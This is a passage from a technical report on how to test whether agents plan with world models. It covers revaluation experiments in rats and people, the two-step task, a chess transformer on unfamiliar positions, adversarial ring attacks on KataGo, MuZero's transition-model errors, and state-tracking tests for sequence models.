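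The successor agent can fail even when only a reward changes, because $M$ describes visits under the agent's usual behavior. Suppose that Y contains two boxes, one holding the reward of 1 and the other empty, and that the agent has learned to open the one with the reward. The experimenter puts the agent at Y and shows it that the empty box now holds a reward of 20. The planner then takes B, but the successor agent still prefers A because its row for B includes no visits to that box. Psychologists call this *policy revaluation*, since the new reward matters only if the agent changes what it does later. Moving the goal in the nine-cell grid has the same effect. If the agent learned $M$ while going "up, then right", $M$ includes no visits to the bottom-right corner from any other cell. An agent that learned by wandering at random would do better, because its $M$ would include visits to every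 cell.

### Rats, levers and people

The two changes in the example correspond roughly to two kinds of maze experiment that the psychologist Edward Tolman made famous. In latent-learning experiments, rats explore a maze without food. When the experimenter later adds food, the rats soon run to it efficiently, which suggests that they had already learned something about the layout. In detour experiments, the experimenter blocks a familiar route and watches what the rats do instead. Latent learning involves a change of reward, so it does not require a full transition model, and *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models it without planning with one.

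Later experimenters made the reward test more controlled. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the standard version, in which an animal learns to press two levers for food pellets of different flavors. The experimenter then makes one flavor unattractive by pairing it with illness in another setting, and offers both levers again without delivering any pellets. An animal that connects each lever with its flavor should avoid the lever for that flavor. Animals pass this test early in training, but after enough practice under suitable conditions they may press both levers as before.

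*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a design that researchers have used to compare reward and route changes directly in people. Participants first see two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then see shortened sequences that begin at the second image, with either the rewards or the final images swapped. Finally, they say which of the original starting images they prefer. The middle image lets researchers teach participants a new route without sending them back to the start.

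In an experiment with 58 people, preferences shifted more after the rewards swapped than after the routes did, and both shifts were clearly larger than in control games where nothing changed. A mixture of planning and a successor strategy fits these results. Neither strategy alone does, because a planner should adapt equally well to both changes and a successor agent should not adapt to a change of route at all. People also took longest to answer after a change of route, when a mixed agent would most need to plan.

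People may plan but learn new routes more slowly than new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. Policy revaluation helps test this idea because it requires people to learn only a new reward. In a second experiment, where participants steered a figure through castle rooms, fewer adapted to policy revaluation than to ordinary reward revaluation. Participants did about as badly on policy revaluation as when the routes changed, so slow learning of routes is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

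An agent can also pass a revaluation test by updating its stored values before it has to choose. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* uses reward revaluation to examine whether people update their choices by replaying memories between decisions. In the example with S, an agent that finds X empty could recall that A used to lead there and lower its stored value for A from 9 to 0. When it returns to S, it only has to look up two stored values. Passing is therefore good evidence that information about what follows an action influenced the choice, but it does not show that the agent predicted anything when it chose.

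### The two-step task

A single revaluation gives the experimenter only one informative choice. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that contains a small revaluation on almost every trial. Participants first choose left or right. Left leads to a red state 70% of the time and a blue state 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. In each state, participants choose between two further options, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drift slowly throughout the experiment, while the 70/30 transitions stay fixed.

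The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose an agent estimates a 0.5 chance of reward in both states. It chooses left, lands in blue, which happens only 30% of the time after left, and wins. It then raises its estimate for blue to 0.75. For a planner, left is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. It should switch to right because right leads to blue more often. An agent that only reinforces its first choice will raise the value of left and choose left again.

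| Previous trial | Reinforced opening choice | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Stay | Stay |
| Rare transition, reward | Stay | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Stay |

The entries are tendencies, since agents also explore and people tend to repeat their choices. Seventeen people did 201 trials each, and as a group they showed both patterns. Reward made them more likely to repeat a choice, and this effect depended on whether the transition was common or rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixes both strategies, the median weight was 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based ones.

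The task can't distinguish a planner from a successor agent because the transitions are fixed. The successor agent stores the same 70/30 expectations in $M$ and multiplies them by the latest rewards, which gives the right-hand column of the table. So the pattern is at most evidence against simple reinforcement of the opening choice.

### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues found two further problems with the task. One is that planning brings almost no advantage. In their simulations, the best planner won on 55.7% of trials and the best simple model-free agent on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choices. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also finds no advantage for planning in the original task. People may try to plan because the experimenter has explained the task's structure to them, but an animal or a network trained only on reward has little incentive to plan.

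To create an incentive to plan, Akam and colleagues simulated a reduced version of the task. Common transitions happen 80% of the time, and each colored state has only one option. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The planner now earns a reward on 64.9% of trials and the simple model-free agent on 59.4%. But the model-free agent also shows the planner's pattern of staying and switching, even though it ignores whether a transition was common or rare.

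An opening choice is correct if it usually leads to the state where reward is currently more likely. After a correct choice, the chance of a common transition with reward or a rare one without is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8. After an incorrect choice, it is 0.2. A planner repeats its choice after either of these two outcomes. The model-free agent also tends to do so, because these outcomes usually follow correct choices, which it already preferred more strongly. Akam and colleagues confirmed that an analyst can remove this effect by including a separate tendency to repeat correct choices in the statistical analysis. The planner's pattern then disappears from the model-free agent's data but remains in the planner's.

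A better analysis does not remove the other problem, which is that richer habits can produce the planner's pattern too. One of the simulated agents treats the last outcome as a cue and learns four rules:

- After a reward in red, choose left.
- After a reward in blue, choose right.
- After no reward in red, choose right.
- After no reward in blue, choose left.

These rules match the planner's column in every row. An agent can learn them through model-free training and doesn't need to change them when red and blue swap. With its settings tuned for reward, this agent wins more often on the reduced task than ordinary model-free agents. An experimenter can still distinguish it from a planner by examining earlier trials, because its choice depends only on the last trial, while a planner's depends on several.

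A *latent-state* agent is harder to distinguish from a planner. It keeps a running estimate of whether red or blue is currently the good state, and follows a fixed rule of choosing left for red and right for blue. If it starts undecided in the reduced task, one reward in blue makes it 80% confident that blue is good, and a second raises this to 94% if it ignores the small chance that the states have just swapped. Its estimate builds up over many trials, so its choices depend on several past trials in nearly the same way as a planner's. It also earned about as much reward as the planner. In this report's terms, it has a state representation but no transition model, because nothing in it records that left leads to red.

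Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting a model of each to the simulated choices, using ten sessions of 10,000 trials per agent. The differences were small, though, and real data sets usually have far fewer trials. They doubt that this problem undermines most of the results on people, who typically do about 200 trials and know the structure from the start. The regularity that a latent-state agent exploits becomes apparent only after red and blue have traded places several times. An animal or neural network with long training has had time to learn it.

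They suggest limiting training, looking at neural activity as well as behavior, and reversing the transitions from time to time. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses reversals. Because left then leads mainly to red at some times and mainly to the other color at others, the rule "red is good, so go left" stops being reliable. A planner that keeps its transition estimates up to date can adjust. A latent-state agent would need to track four situations, one for each combination of good state and current transitions, and store a choice for each. This is more complicated but quite feasible, so reversals make the habit less likely but don't rule it out, especially if they are frequent in training.

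### A network trained without a model

The objection became important for artificial agents when researchers gave the two-step task to a recurrent network, whose activations carry over from one step to the next, so it can keep track of recent events without changing its weights. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) trained such a network by a model-free method. Common transitions occurred 75% of the time, and in each episode one second-stage state, chosen at random, gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The network's choices followed the planner's pattern. The paper calls this surprising, given the training method, but concedes that the pattern has other interpretations and cites Akam and colleagues.

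Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) repeated the experiment in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They froze the weights before testing, so the network could adapt only through its changing activations. Its choices still depended on rewards and transitions in the way expected of a planner, even when the analysis covered up to five previous trials. This makes the four-rule habit an unlikely explanation. The network also estimated future reward. The prediction errors (the gaps between expected and actual outcomes) of the one trained network they analyzed closely tracked those of a model-based algorithm, with $r^2 = 0.89$. The match with a model-free algorithm was practically zero.

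These results show that model-free training can produce a network that adapts quickly to new rewards with no further training, but not that the network does so by predicting where left and right lead. In the 2016 version, the transitions were the same in every episode, so the network could have performed just as well by learning the fixed rule "if blue is good, go right."

Later work suggests that networks trained this way behave more like latent-state agents than planners. Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained their own recurrent networks on the task and fitted several families of strategies to the choice probabilities. Planners and latent-state agents both fitted well overall, but only the latent-state model matched the networks' probabilities trial by trial. With more training, the networks' activity came closer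 to the latent-state pattern. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It plots how each trial changes a trained network's preference, and the plots look more like those of an agent doing Bayesian inference about the task's state than those of model-based reinforcement learning.

The best current interpretation is therefore that the network represents which state is good and applies a learned rule to it. To test whether it can also plan, an experimenter would have to reverse the transitions. Reversing them only at test would be unfair, because a planner with the old transitions fixed in its weights would fail too. The network would need some training in which transitions change, and the test would then need to include a change it had not practiced.

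Recent tests of Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments, illustrate how easily a task can seem to require more than it does. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that an agent needs at least three components to perform the two-step task: learning from feedback, an internal representation of the transitions for evaluating opening choices, and a memory that lasts from the choice to the outcome. But the four-rule agent has no representation of the transitions and still earns more than ordinary model-free agents on the reduced task. The argument may be right about how people usually approach the task, but good performance alone does not establish that Centaur, or any other system, represents the transitions internally.

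*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gave Centaur a simpler test. One of two options gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials these probabilities swapped. In some runs Centaur chose each option about half the time, as if it were ignoring the rewards. This shows a weakness in adapting to feedback, but it is weak evidence about whether Centaur has a transition model. An agent experiences the new rewards directly when it chooses, so it could eventually adapt just by updating stored action values.

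### Navigating a maze that keeps changing

Navigation offers many more routes than a task with two choices, and an agent's route can reveal differences that don't appear in its final score. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) compared nine rats, eighteen people and three kinds of simulated agent in a maze called Tartarus, a ten-by-ten grid of removable sections with a hidden goal. The rats ran through a physical maze, and the people explored a virtual copy through a headset. After training with every section in place, they all faced the same 25 layouts with gaps in the floor, with ten trials on each layout and 45 seconds per trial to reach the goal.

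When a gap blocked the learned route, the simulated model-free agents tended to stay in the same area, and they did worse as later trials required longer journeys. The successor agents made similar errors at first but learned to avoid dead ends after a few trials. The model-based agents generally found the best routes, but they had to explore a new layout before they could search it usefully.

De Cothi and colleagues made each algorithm follow the actual path of a rat or person and calculated how probable each step was under that algorithm's values. The successor representation gave the best fit on 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials, and the model-free algorithm gave the worst fit overall. When the agents chose their own routes, the successor agents' paths were again the closest to those of both species. In the first five trials of a new layout, however, people's paths were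 closer to the model-based agents' paths, and they became more like the successor agents' paths later on.

The model-based agents came closest to people in how often they reached the goal, but the successor agents' choices along the way were more like people's. A tester who measured only success rates could easily have concluded that people were planning throughout.

The result still does not establish that rats or people store a successor representation. The best of three algorithms may still be a poor description of the strategies an animal could use. Both species could also see some of the gaps ahead, whereas the simulated planner had to discover the new layout by exploring. In addition, ten trials of direct experience with each change let a successor agent correct its $M$. The first attempt at a new layout is closer to a true revaluation test, and in many layouts both species reached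 the goal on that attempt, sometimes by a nearly optimal route.

Taking a shortcut doesn't by itself show that an agent has a world model, although researchers have long treated efficient detours and shortcuts as the hallmark of a cognitive map, an internal representation of the environment that supports new inferences. An agent whose state representation tracks only the direction and distance of its goal will walk through a newly opened gap that lies in that direction, without storing where any move leads. A route that begins by leading away from the goal is a stronger test, because an agent that heads straight for the goal will run into the barrier. Some of the Tartarus layouts had barriers wrapped around the goal for this purpose, and the model-free agents often failed when they had to move away from the goal to reach it.

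## Behavioral tests with unfamiliar positions in chess and Go

The maze experiments changed what a move would do, but a tester can also keep the rules the same and put an agent in a situation absent from its training. Chess and Go suit such tests because their exact rules let a program check whether a move is legal, and a strong engine can evaluate how good it is. A chess network with no built-in search plays sensibly in many positions unlike those it learned from, but a Go program that searches with the exact rules loses to opponents that amateurs can beat.

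### A chess network that copies a search engine

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate the chess engine Stockfish. The network has about 270 million weights. It receives a text description of the current board and assigns a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves. The researchers took the most probable move, without filtering out illegal ones.

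The network has no built-in search, but its training data came from search. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in a position, and the highest-scoring move became the label. The network could therefore have learned the results of planning without learning to plan, much as an action table can store them. Because the network receives the whole board as input, these tests also provide little evidence about whether it could keep track of a game by itself.

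Mészáros and colleagues removed roughly 2.5 million of the about 528 million positions in the original data. In each removed position, a player had more pieces of one type than chess normally allows, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same color. This happens in real games only after a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. The researchers then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones, including positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. In the most extreme set, White has a king, two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights against a lone black king.

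| Positions | Legal moves | Matches with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-colored bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.7% |
| Extreme knight-and-rook boards | 90.2% | 2.0% |

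The network's legal play holds up much better than its agreement with Stockfish, but the two columns need different baselines. On a board with fifty legal moves, an agent choosing at random among all 1,968 outputs would play legally about 2.5% of the time, so 90.2% is impressive. An agent choosing at random among the fifty legal moves would match Stockfish 2% of the time, so the network shows no sign of skill on the knight-and-rook boards. However, a mismatch there is weak evidence of a bad move, because White is so far ahead that many moves may win equally well.

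Puzzles avoid this problem because each has essentially one good move, and the network did only slightly worse on the unfamiliar ones. It completely solved 58.8% of the familiar puzzles and 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar puzzles had slightly shorter solutions on average, at 3.4 moves compared with 3.7, which may have made them easier. The network also chooses one move at a time from the board it receives, so a complete solution does not show that it computed the whole line at the start.

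A simple habit can do well on the Chess960 starting positions. Pushing the d-pawn two squares is legal in all 959 of them and was Stockfish's first choice in 150 (15.6%). An agent that always made this move would play legal moves more often than the network and match Stockfish only somewhat less often. The network's choices varied little, and it pushed either the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares in 695 of the positions, while Stockfish did so in 267.

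### Whole games with new starts and new goals

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, with 100 games against each. In standard chess it scored 61% and came third of the six players. In Chess960 it scored 36% and came fifth. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so clumsy opening moves can't explain the drop. A more likely reason is that the network's move choices suit the kinds of position that arise from the standard start, while Stockfish searches in the same way from any start.

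On the public chess site Lichess, the network's ratings in the two variants were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that this is because human players also lose the benefit of memorized openings in Chess960. But the opponents also differed greatly between the variants. Humans were the opponents in 57% of the Chess960 games and only 14% of the standard ones, and the average opponent was rated 2041 in Chess960 and 1572 in standard chess.

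Horde changes Black's goal as well as the starting position. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network still made legal moves 96% of the time, but it came last in its tournament with a score of 15%. This result is weak evidence about whether the network plans, because the network received no information that Black's goal had changed. Even a perfect planner built to checkmate the white king would have had no goal to plan toward. But a habit of capturing pieces remains useful to Black in Horde, and the network did capture pieces.

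### What legal play rules out

Memorization cannot explain the network's 99.6% legal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles, because the researchers had removed every position of that kind from the training data. General rules for each piece could explain it. The rule "a rook may slide along a row until something blocks it" applies to any board, and following it doesn't require predicting the next board. A position can also have zero probability in training and still consist entirely of familiar parts, since a third queen, for example, moves just as the first two do.

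A chess player may not leave their own king open to capture, so whether a move is legal can depend on the position it produces. A piece is *pinned* if it shields its king from an enemy piece, so that moving it would break this rule. All four of the network's illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles involved pinned pieces. The error was rare among the 342 positions with a pinned piece, though in many of the others the network may have had no reason to move that piece anyway. A network could avoid the error by predicting the board after the move. It could also avoid it by checking the present board for a lone defender on a line between its king and an attacker.

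Good moves in unfamiliar puzzles are somewhat better evidence of look-ahead than legal moves, since a tactic works only because of the moves that follow. But many tactics have recognizable shapes, and the network was trained on hundreds of millions of positions labeled with the right answer, so it could have learned to recognize them without looking ahead. More direct evidence of look-ahead in a chess network comes from the activations of another network, Leela.

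Models with high average accuracy can also fail often against an adversary. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, trained models on lists of chess moves, without giving them the board. The models with the most training data continued ordinary test games legally between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. The researchers then matched their models against an opponent that always chooses the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. Against this opponent, most of the models made an illegal move in nearly every game.

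One model, trained on 16 million human games, seemed to resist the attack, making an illegal move in only about 39% of games. The figure rose to 86% when the attack began after 30 random legal moves by each player instead of a familiar opening. These models have to work out where the pieces are, and the network of Mészáros and colleagues doesn't, so the result does not carry over directly. But it shows that a model's legality rate on sampled positions is a poor guide to how often it will play legally in positions an opponent could steer toward.

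### A Go program that searches with the exact rules

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself and plays far above human level. Its network estimates how promising each move is and how likely the current player is to win, and a tree search uses these estimates to choose a move. The search starts from the true board state and applies the rules of Go exactly, so its transition model is perfect. If failure in unfamiliar positions were a sign that a program lacked the true state, an accurate transition model or the ability to use its predictions to choose moves, KataGo should not fail in them.

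In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of it, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits per move, which is enough for superhuman play. (A visit is one pass of the search, which usually adds one position to its tree.) At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. It loses to human amateurs, so its wins against KataGo don't come from being good at Go.

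*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the attack. The opponent builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it, and the opponent then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and fell sharply shortly before the capture, often only one move before.

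### How a bad evaluation defeats a perfect model

The search cannot follow most lines to the end of the game. It applies some sequence of moves $a_1, \dots, a_d$ to the current position $s$, arrives at a later position $T(s, a_1, \dots, a_d)$, and scores it with the network's estimate $\hat v$. The score of the line is

$$\hat v\big(T(s, a_1, \dots, a_d)\big).$$

KataGo has $T$ exactly right, but this doesn't correct errors in $\hat v$. Suppose saving the ring gives up a few points, so the network scores positions after the rescue at 0.97. It scores positions after a move elsewhere at 0.99, although the ring is then lost and the true value is close to zero. Every line that stops before the capture contains the same error, so averaging their scores still gives 0.99. The search therefore rates the losing move higher until enough of its lines reach the capture.

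This can take a lot of search. If the capture were 15 moves away and the search had to try three moves at each turn, there would be $3^{15}$, or about 14 million, lines to examine. KataGo searches more selectively, but it relies on the same network to choose which moves to search. Wang and colleagues found that more search makes the attack less successful, as we would expect from this explanation.

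In a 2023 discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, offered a hypothesis about why the network misjudges rings. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighboring points. The network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own liberties. This works for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree, but in a ring the total can return to stones it has already passed and count their liberties again. If a ring of twenty stones has five liberties, a total that travels around twice reaches ten, and a group in danger looks safe. Large endangered rings appear in perhaps fewer than one in a thousand games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

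Wu supported this with a test: if someone edits a position to break the ring but leaves the inner group surrounded, the misjudgment goes away. This is good evidence that the ring matters, though it doesn't confirm the account of double counting. Wu was more than 70% confident only in the broad explanation, that a convolutional network had seen too few large rings, and said the details might be wrong. In this report's terms, the likely cause is a heuristic inside a planner. The heuristic is nearly right in almost every game but badly wrong in a class of positions that an opponent can create on purpose.

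### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions that contained rings. This worked against the original attack, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacking program further, and it won 47% of games against the same network when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

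Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to break later versions and two other defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One defense alternated between training an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which lets distant points exchange information directly. The table gives the results against rings when the defender used 65,536 visits per move. The December 2023 figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

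| Defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so these figures can't be used to rank the defenses, but they show that every defender still had the weakness. The later attacks use rings of other sizes or put different shapes inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, but a network that had learned to handle one version often failed on the next. The vision transformer result is also evidence that the convolutional design is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn about rings. This fits well with Wu's account, in which rings are rare.

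Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness that does not involve a ring. KataGo gives up two stones in a situation where it needs to take one back, but taking it back would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The attacker won 91% of games this way against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo misjudged the position even though its search had the rule available and its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason.

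KataGo has since become stronger. Its developers' update log lists new networks up to April 2026 but no tests against ring attacks. The developers have also released a transformer network, and *Transformers are here*, by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that it misreads complicated fights less often. These improvements are not evidence that the weakness to ring attacks has been fixed, because earlier gains in strength did not fix it.

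This weakness is largely separate from ordinary playing strength. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, won an official game against KataGo, but with a two-stone handicap in his favor, as 천 (2026) reports in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. A member of Wang's team, a Go expert but not a champion, had used rings to beat an earlier KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start.

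### MuZero on actions it rarely takes

Unlike KataGo, MuZero has to learn its transition model, which He and colleagues found less accurate for unfamiliar policies. To test this on individual action sequences, they took states that trained agents reach and listed every possible sequence of eight actions in the balancing task Cart Pole, and of four actions in the task Lunar Lander and the game Breakout. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them and compared the predicted rewards with the real ones. The errors were larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's behavior became less varied.

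This matters for planning because search is most useful when it finds something better than the agent's current policy. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, He and colleagues found that models from early in training made large errors when evaluating the same agent's later, better policies. A search that relies on such a model may miss a good plan because the model undervalues it.

He et al. then removed the learned policy's guidance, so that the search initially treated all actions alike. They also replaced the network's value estimates with the rewards from random continuations inside the model, to isolate the model's contribution. The unguided search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It partly worked in Cart Pole, but did much worse than the same search with the exact rules. With guidance restored, the search improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in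 Breakout.

MuZero and KataGo thus fail in different parts but for a similar reason. Each generates its own training data, so situations that its policy avoids stay rare, and errors about them go uncorrected. An agent that plans at every step can still depend on staying close to what it usually does. It may also depend little on the planning. In a study by Jessica Hamrick and others, cited by He and colleagues, search at test time added little to MuZero's policy network for most tasks. One possible reason is that the policy was already close to the best available.

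### Explaining a success or a failure

A result in an unfamiliar situation helps distinguish two explanations only if they predict different results. Suppose a planner would solve 70% of unfamiliar puzzles and a pattern-recognizing network would solve 60%. Each solved puzzle favors the planner by only 7 to 6, and each unsolved one favors the pattern-recognizing network by 4 to 3. A thousand puzzles would be plenty to tell them apart if both rates were known, but nobody knows these rates in advance.

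An agent may succeed in a new situation because it predicted the consequences of its actions, but also because its rules are general, the situation has familiar parts, or the scoring accepts many answers. The same explanations apply when an agent solves larger puzzles than any in its training, such as bigger Sokoban levels. Success is the strongest evidence of prediction when a tester has written down the plausible simple rules and checked that they fail, as one could do with "always push the d-pawn" in Chess960.

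A failure has at least as many explanations, but a tester can often check them by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause of failure | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A rule does not cover the case | "Up, then right" when a cell is blocked | Remove the new feature and see whether performance returns |
| The transition model is wrong | MuZero on actions it rarely takes | Substitute the exact rules |
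| The evaluation is wrong | KataGo and rings | Substitute a better evaluation, keeping the search |
| The search is too short | KataGo with few visits | Allow more search |
| The agent has the wrong goal | Horde, playing Black | Supply the new goal |

Different implementations can produce the same results on these checks. KataGo's evaluation was at fault, yet more search still helped somewhat, because a long enough search reaches the capture and no longer depends on the evaluation's estimate. Removing the ring also restored KataGo's judgment, as it would for an agent with no search. Substituting a part is more informative, and it was possible in MuZero because the transition model is a separate component. The chess network has no such component, so researchers would first have to find any transition model it contains among its weights and activations.

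## Testing whether a sequence model keeps track of states

The chess network of Mészáros and colleagues received the whole board before every move. A *sequence model* receives only a history, such as a list of chess moves or a taxi's turns, and learns to predict the next item. To continue the game or the ride correctly, it has to infer the current state from that history or use a shortcut that doesn't require the state. Researchers can look for evidence of which it does in its outputs or in how it adapts to new tasks.

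### Why valid next steps are weak evidence

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a simplified version of Connect-4. Two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random, ignoring all earlier moves, picks a legal move in more than 99% of states. Nearly every state allows all seven moves, so checking whether the next move is legal rarely distinguishes this program from one that tracks how full each column is.

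A model that is right about every possible next step after every possible history is also right about all longer continuations, since these are series of next steps. But a model can be right about almost every next step and still have almost no information about the state.

### Histories that allow the same continuations

A taxi starts at the southwest corner of a town with four avenues running north to south and four streets running east to west, all two-way. "East, north" and "north, east" both take it to Second Avenue and Second Street, while "east, east, north" takes it to Third Avenue and Second Street. The taxi can go in all four directions from either intersection, so the legal next moves are identical. But it can go east twice only from Second Avenue, because from Third Avenue the second move would take it off the map.

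In general, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations, however long. This is the idea behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages. If $L$ is the set of valid sequences, the histories $s$ and $s'$ lead to the same state when, for every continuation $x$,

$$sx \in L \iff s'x \in L.$$

The theorem applies to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Under the theorem, two situations count as the same state if no sequence of moves could distinguish them.

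Vafa and colleagues turned this principle into two tests. A sequence model gives every possible next step some probability, so they count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each step in it a probability above 1%.

- The *compression test* uses two histories that lead to the same state. The tester samples 30 continuations from the model after one history and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. A single rejection means that the pair fails.
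- The *distinction test* uses two histories that lead to different states. The tester finds the shortest continuations that are valid after one history but not the other, such as "east, east" in the town. *Recall* is the share of these that the model accepts after the right history and rejects after the other. *Precision* starts from the continuations that the model itself treats differently and measures how many of them really do separate the two states.

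A model needs to pass both the compression test and the distinction test. The random Connect-4 program treats all histories alike, so it would pass every compression test, but its recall on the distinction test is zero.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination, a series of compass directions and an end marker. The origins and destinations came from real taxi rides, but the researchers generated the routes. They made three data sets: 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million paths that are shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and 91 million random walks.

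All three models did well on the usual tests but worse on the new ones. On the usual tests, almost 100% of their top predictions for the next turn were legal, and the shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origins and destinations. A probe trained on the models' activations could usually identify the current intersection.

| Training routes | Intersection identified by probe | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid rides, 1% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
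|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

For the detour columns, the researchers replaced each of the model's turns with a random legal turn at the stated probability, always leaving a route to the destination. Shortest-path training rides average about 38 turns, so if the test rides were similar, a 1% chance per turn would divert about a third of them. At that rate, the shortest-path model failed on 31% of rides, compared with 1% without detours. This suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail, and that it had not learned how to rejoin a route.

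The random-walk model was trained on random taxi routes, so detours were less unusual for it. It distinguished different states almost perfectly but still failed half of the compression tests. If the tests had covered only one step ahead, it would have scored 100% on compression too.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. They generated rides between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and used real streets wherever these fitted the directions. When a model made an impossible turn, their algorithm added a false street, choosing the one that allowed the largest number of the following turns. The map for the random-walk model had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's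 errors were not just random. The reconstructed map would explain the model's outputs, but the model need not have such a map stored inside it.

### Othello models trained on different games

The same tests separated two models that earlier researchers had trained on Othello, a board game in which players place and flip tiles. One was trained on championship games and the other on computer-generated games. Both predicted legal moves well, and probes could decode the board from both. However, the championship model scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the model trained on computer-generated games scored 0.98 and 1.00.

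The 1% threshold may exaggerate this gap. A model of strong play should give a legal but terrible move a very low probability, and the test then counts that move as rejected. Two move sequences that reach the same board may also come from different kinds of players, who would continue differently. The detour results avoid both problems because they only measure whether the model's own moves are legal. When random legal moves replaced 10% of a model's choices, the championship model completed 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the other model. Training on data that includes bad moves and odd routes seems to favor keeping track of the state, because the usual patterns of good play are less help in predicting what comes next.

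### A good map inside the taxi model

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the activations of the random-walk taxi model and concluded that the model has an accurate map but sometimes fails to track the current position on it.

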